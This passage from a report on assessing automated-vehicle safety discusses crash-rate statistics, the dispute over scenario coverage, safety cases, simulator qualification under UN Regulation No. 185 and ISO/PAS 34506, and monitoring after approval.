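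The method is conservative only about what the assessor includes in the model. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study records that count failures without distinguishing their types. For a safety monitor, an unnecessary intervention and a missed danger would both be counted as failures. Salako and Muhammad find that conclusions from such records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the records cautiously.

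### The dispute about coverage

All these methods depend on how often scenarios occur. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, argues that testers first need a theory of coverage, meaning a way to show that their tests include every kind of danger that matters. Some American companies claim 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. In an October 2026 interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai (肖 (2026), *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, "A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis"), he says such figures are not evidence of safety and that there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe without a coverage criterion. Sifakis has advised the ride-hailing company Cao Cao Mobility, which plans its own robotaxis, since June 2026.

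Zhao and colleagues argue that coverage doesn't give a risk estimate. Even if a test campaign reaches 100% on a coverage criterion, the probability of a crash in the next random scenario is still unknown.

Sifakis's argument is too strong if taken literally. If one software release drove 10 billion miles in an accurate simulator without a fatal crash, and those miles were a random sample of real driving, the rule of three would put its fatal crash rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles, about one thirty-sixth of the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Nobody would need a list of the situations the car met, because random sampling would include each about as often as it occurs in real driving.

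However, companies would have to show that their miles meet those conditions, and the total number of miles doesn't show this. A record of no accidents would even be suspicious. On real roads, Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, including those that other drivers cause. At that rate, they would have about 6,700 in 10 billion miles. A simulator that produced none would probably be leaving out other drivers' mistakes.

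Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that developers should explain how simulated miles correspond to real conditions, and should choose scenarios using statistics of real situations, with extra attention to rare, severe dangers. This is closer to what the statisticians want, but Sifakis still maintains that random testing can't provide sufficient evidence, however many miles it covers. That is true if the goal is to find every rare danger, but random testing can still bound the overall rate.

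Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, add that a car may pass a test by luck. Suppose it joins a main road without slowing for an approaching car that has priority. If both drive at the same constant speed and can collide only when both are within 5 metres of the merging point, the careless car still passes as long as their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres. This is a good reason to use harder tests when looking for faults, but it doesn't invalidate a crash rate from random scenarios, since the same luck occurs on real roads in the same proportion.

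Coverage depends on the step size the tester chooses. The 130,000 cut-ins in steps of one metre and one kilometre per hour cover 100% of the grid. If the tester halves the steps, the same tests cover only about 13% of it, although the evidence hasn't changed. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, set a useful requirement that two sets of tests with equal coverage should give about the same score. Grid coverage doesn't guarantee this, since a set that includes rain may give a very different score from one that doesn't.

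Some researchers propose testing the most difficult situations that a car could still handle safely, and inferring that it will also handle easier ones. This could greatly reduce the number of tests, but it works only if the system is what they call rational, meaning that passing a hard test implies passing easier versions. The system must also be able to repeat its successes, including when it starts partway through a manoeuvre it has completed. In a 2025 paper, they tested eight open-source driving systems and found that most didn't have these properties. Autoware's crashes in low-risk roundabout cases in the Michigan tests are an example.

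The method also assumes that other road users obey traffic rules, so that a system doesn't fail the test because of a crash it couldn't have prevented. This assumption is reasonable for judging the software, but it omits part of the risk to passengers. Many of the fatal crashes in Chandler, for instance, began when somebody broke a traffic rule.

Coverage can contribute to a risk estimate if testers measure it by how often scenarios occur. Let A be the set of scenarios that the tests cover, θ_A the failure probability within it, and Op(A) the share of real scenarios that belong to it. Even if the system fails in every scenario outside A,

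$$\theta \le Op(A)\,\theta_A + \bigl(1 - Op(A)\bigr)$$

If the tests cover 99.9% of the scenarios the car will meet and the system never fails in them, the failure rate is at most one in 1,000 scenarios. Lowering that bound to one in a million requires covering 99.9999%. To calculate the bound, the tester needs a reason to trust the results between the tested points, which is Sifakis's concern, and the distribution of scenarios in operation, which Zhao and colleagues ask for.

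*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares the mix of conditions in a set of tests, such as weather and road type, with an estimate of the mix on real roads. Because the real mix has to be inferred from limited data, the method gives a range for how representative the tests are instead of a single score. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to use this measure to justify the assessor's confidence that one set of conditions is no worse than another.

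## UN Regulation No. 185 and the qualification of simulators

A manufacturer seeking approval for an automated driving system must turn its simulated, track and road results into an argument that an authority can check. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for this, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). The new rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task, while Regulation No. 157 covers only lane keeping on motorways. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles within the scope of Regulation No. 185.

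The manufacturer needs a safety management system, which is a set of audited procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. It also has to combine tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), written for the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that no single method is sufficient. In a safety case, the manufacturer sets out its reasons for considering the system safe. After release, it has to monitor the vehicles and report on their performance. Each vehicle must also carry a device that stores safety-relevant data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

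### A level of safety without a pass mark

The regulation requires, "as a general concept", the system's safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) quotes this wording from the April 2026 proposal. The department considers such a driver safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless.

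Regulation No. 157 uses the same phrase but adds a formula and two model drivers. The new rules give manufacturers more freedom. A proposed guidance text, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets them use a reference driver, a list of expected behaviors or a combination, with no presumption that one approach is better than another. Manufacturers have to explain their choice, which can decide the result, since one of Regulation No. 157's model drivers crashes in the 10-metre cut-in and the other does not.

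According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Gardner links this approach to the complexity of automated driving and the wish to avoid favoring any one technology. The approach also suits both countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale and the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. A fixed list of tests would cover few of the situations a driverless car meets.

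The drawback is a vaguer standard. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected that the draft's comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria, because neither the manufacturer nor the regulator can tell whether a system complies. It also warned that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" without independent evaluation.

These objections are justified, but a numerical limit would still require judgment. An authority that set a maximum crash rate would have to decide whether to trust the manufacturer's estimate, including the traffic model and simulator used to produce it.

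### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. It falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognize each other's vehicle approvals. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives those members six months to object. The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect sooner, in about a month. The regulation won't bind countries that object or give notice that they will not apply it yet.

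GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty and works differently. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, the forum establishes a global regulation by vote, and each member then begins its own process for adopting all or part of it. A member that can't do so has to tell the forum why. GTR 26 therefore doesn't give any manufacturer permission to sell a car.

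The guidance on applying both texts will come later still. The forum received it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Authorities could therefore receive their first applications under Regulation No. 185 before the guidance on judging them is final.

### From 10,000 simulated cut-ins to a safety claim

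A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. If a manufacturer simulates 10,000 motorway cut-ins and the system never crashes, the record of those runs is evidence. The manufacturer must establish several smaller claims before it can use that evidence to claim that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.

| Claim | What the argument has to establish | A doubt it has to answer |
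|---|---|---|
| This release did not crash in 10,000 simulated cut-ins | The records are complete and come from this release | Would the simulator have registered a light contact? |
| It crashes in fewer than 3 in 10,000 simulated cut-ins | The runs are a random sample of the cut-ins it will meet | Did engineers choose the cases, or cut off the extreme ones? |
| It crashes in fewer than 3 in 10,000 real cut-ins | The system would also pass those tests on the road | Are the simulated brakes or sensors too good? |
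| It has fewer than 19 cut-in crashes per million kilometres | It meets one cut-in every 16 km | Does its way of driving invite more cut-ins? |
| It is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | It does well enough in all other situations too, and the benchmark is sound | How often does such a driver crash, and how badly? |

The second claim uses the rule of three, with 95% confidence. The fourth uses the frequency that TNO found on Dutch highways. Nineteen crashes per million kilometres is a weak limit for one type of situation. To lower the limit to one crash per million kilometres, the manufacturer would need about 190,000 crash-free runs, even with a perfect simulator.

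The step from simulated to real cut-ins is much harder to support. Suppose that the manufacturer repeats 100 randomly chosen runs on a track and the system passes every time. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the runs that pass in simulation could still fail on the track. Adding the 0.03% from the 10,000 simulated runs hardly changes this limit, so the 100 track tests determine it almost entirely. The system could therefore crash in about 3% of real cut-ins, or once every 530 km. (Each limit has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%.)

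The manufacturer can get more from those 100 tests by measuring distances as well as counting passes. If the simulated and real gaps never differ by more than half a metre, a simulated run with 3 metres to spare is much better evidence than one with 10 centimetres. The manufacturer still has to argue that larger errors are very unlikely. In the one false pass at GoMentum Station, the simulation overestimated the distance to the pedestrian by almost 4 metres.

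It also requires records that contain the distances. Salako and Muhammad conclude that the fidelity of operational evidence limits which reliability claims an assessor can justify. The same applies to simulation records. If they contain only "crash" or "no crash", nobody can later tell how many of the 10,000 passes were narrow.

Without further evidence, the manufacturer can claim only that this release, in this simulator, crashes in fewer than 3 in 10,000 cut-ins drawn from this distribution. The safety case is useful because it lets an assessor see and challenge each missing step. But a safety case can have all the right headings and still contain a weak argument, which is why Consumer Reports wants independent experts to check it.

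### When a simulator counts as credible

The third claim in the table depends on the simulator, and the new rules require virtual test environments to meet credibility criteria. A virtual test environment is the complete toolchain, including the models of the vehicle, sensors, road and traffic. The criteria cover its intended use, its validation against physical tests, the uncertainty of its results, the people and software versions involved, and the conditions it can be extended to.

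A simulator is credible only for a stated use. For example, a simulator that supplies exact positions instead of images can't test an end-to-end system that goes directly from camera images to driving decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, partly because their failures are hard to reproduce and explain.

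The authority can run confirmatory tests to check the claims in a safety case. A proposed explanation on GlobalAutoRegs allows these tests to be virtual if they are within the toolchain's scope and capability. A virtual test can reveal that a manufacturer chose only easy scenarios, but a test run on the manufacturer's own simulator won't reveal an error in that simulator.

To validate the simulator, the manufacturer compares its results with those of physical tests. The manufacturer should decide in advance what to measure and how large an error to accept, since otherwise almost any result can look close enough. The acceptable error depends on how narrowly the system passes its tests. An error of half a metre in the stopping position hardly matters if the system usually stops with 10 metres to spare, but it matters a great deal if the margin is only half a metre.

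Validation leaves some uncertainty about the simulator's accuracy, and the test result should reflect it. In the 10-metre cut-in from the start of this report, a system that starts braking after half a second at 6 m/s² matches the other car's speed with about 5 centimetres to spare. If the real car brakes 10% less strongly than the simulated one, it needs 10.6 metres and crashes. A manufacturer that knows only that its braking model is accurate to within 10% should not count this run as a clear pass.

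Evidence from simulation depends on version control and competent staff. Suppose engineers validate a simulator in March, install a new tyre model in May and run the 10,000 cut-ins in June. The validation then doesn't cover the version they used for the tests. To repeat the tests or investigate a later crash, they need the exact versions of the driving software, simulator, maps and scenario files. They also need people who understand the simulator well enough to notice an implausible result.

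A simulator that works in one set of conditions may not work in another. Suppose that the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² and the real car at 7.6, so the simulated brakes are about 5% too strong. The real car needs 0.9 metres more to stop from 60 km/h and 4.3 metres more from 130 km/h. A manufacturer that validated the simulator at 60 km/h, with a tolerance of 1 metre, would have accepted it. The error in stopping distance grows with speed even though the percentage error in braking stays the same, and that percentage could also change in rain. Relying on the simulator outside the validated conditions requires additional physical tests or a good physical reason to expect the errors to stay small.

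Checking each part of a simulator separately can also miss problems. In the 11-metre cut-in under Regulation No. 157, a delay of 0.06 seconds is enough to cause a crash. If the sensor model and the brake model each omit a 0.04-second delay, neither error alone would change the result, but both together would. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls for methods that assess a whole assembly from the credibility of its parts. It compares five approaches to credibility and finds that they depend largely on what developers report about their own work. This is a particular weakness when a car company buys models from suppliers and can't inspect them.

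### Qualifying the simulator with ISO/PAS 34506

In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first international scheme for qualifying a virtual test environment for automated vehicles. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the scheme, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, covers the environment's performance, development process and use. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster and with less consensus than a full standard.

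A simulator could do well on one of these and badly on another. Its developers might adjust it until it closely matches 50 track tests, which wouldn't show that it would match others. Evidence about the development process helps to expose this, for example by showing whether the developers kept some tests back for validation. A careful team can still build a simulator whose simulated camera is unrealistically good, and only a comparison with real images will show it. An accurate, well-built simulator also gives misleading results if somebody validates it only on dry roads and then uses it for icy ones.

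This combination provides some of the evidence about a simulator's development that Zhao and colleagues wanted to add to their statistical check. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, one of the two leaders of the ISO project, also worked on the Bayesian method for reusing evidence from other conditions. The difficulty with rare crashes remains, though. A good development process makes large errors less likely, but nobody has shown by how much, so the missing number in the cut-in example is still unknown.

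Highways News reports that the specification can support an application under Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. Qualification applies only to the simulator. The scenarios run on a qualified simulator may still be unrepresentative, and the driving system may still fail them.

The specification may need to change quickly. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driving-software company which contributed to the specification, hopes it will develop to cover the latest simulation methods. World models, which are neural networks that generate the scene, will be difficult to assess because they have no separate tyre or camera model to check.

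### What Europe and China accept from simulation

The European Union already accepts simulated results as evidence for approving fully automated vehicles, if the manufacturer shows that its toolchain is credible. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), credibility depends on five properties: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system's ODD. If virtual results don't match physical ones well enough, the approval authority can ask for more tests. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* calls these rules a useful baseline, but finds them general and qualitative. Two authorities could therefore disagree about whether the same simulator's errors are small enough.

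China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect in July 2027. It follows the UN approach of combining several kinds of test, so simulation can provide part of the evidence. The main difference is that China adds uniform test scenarios, according to a June 2026 Beijing Daily report based on information from the industry ministry. The ministry also describes the standard's requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems as more detailed than GTR 26's.

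Uniform scenarios make it easier to compare manufacturers, and they prevent a company from testing only the situations that its system handles well. However, developers can tune a system to them, so one that passes every standard cut-in may have learned to handle only those cut-ins. The results also give no crash rate unless somebody weights them by exposure. The European approach lets a manufacturer choose scenarios that fit its own ODD, but then the authority has to check whether the choice was fair. An authority could reduce both tuning and selective testing by combining a common set of scenarios with some that it keeps secret.

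### Uncertainty that remains after approval

Eriksson (2026), a researcher at Lund University, criticises the European regulation in *A Laboratory on the Road* for approving automated driving systems without resolving the uncertainty about how they behave on open roads. Eriksson argues that nobody can fully inspect or verify this behaviour in a laboratory. The regulation responds by limiting where a system may drive, testing its overall behaviour in scenarios instead of inspecting how its parts work, and relying on road tests and monitoring after release. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and use, and makes the public subjects in "a continuously extended laboratory". Much of the criticism also applies to Regulation No. 185, which combines scenario tests with monitoring after release.

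Regulators have good reasons for monitoring vehicles after approval. Kalra and Paddock's figures show that no realistic test program can measure a death rate before release. Consumer Reports, which supports the requirement, points out that software updates and new operating areas can make an old safety case wrong. Some of the missing links in the cut-in example, such as how often people cut in on the system itself, are much easier to measure once a fleet is on the road. The Department for Transport considers it unrealistic to expect no collisions. British law requires the government to assess the performance of self-driving vehicles every year.

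Monitoring can reveal an increase in common crashes sooner than an increase in rare ones. Suppose that 100 driverless cars each cover 60,000 km a year, or 6 million km in total. At the human rates that Waymo uses as its benchmark, they would have about 14 injury crashes a year and 0.8 crashes with a serious injury or death. At twice those rates, they would have about 28 and 1.6. An authority would probably notice the increase in injury crashes within a year, but not the increase in serious ones.

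By then, there would have been about 14 more injury crashes than with human drivers. With 10,000 cars, that many extra crashes would happen in less than four days, and if the reports took a month to arrive, there would be nearly 120. Eriksson is right that people on the road bear this risk. Authorities can limit it by keeping fleets small at first and requiring fast reports, but they can't eliminate it by asking for more simulation.

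According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented research in October 2026 on indicators that could reveal danger before anybody is hurt. The researchers used the American SHRP2 recordings, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. But crashes are so rare that most warnings from such an indicator would come from normal driving. The recordings show only human drivers, so the scores may not apply to automated systems.

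The UN group that maintains the rules plans to discuss these indicators, the safety-case provisions and the assessment of a competent and careful driver at a meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026 (listed by GlobalAutoRegs). Consumer Reports wants American manufacturers to report the distance driven as well as the crashes. Without the distance, an authority could not tell whether 28 injury crashes happened over 6 million km, twice the human rate, or over 12 million km, the same as the human rate.
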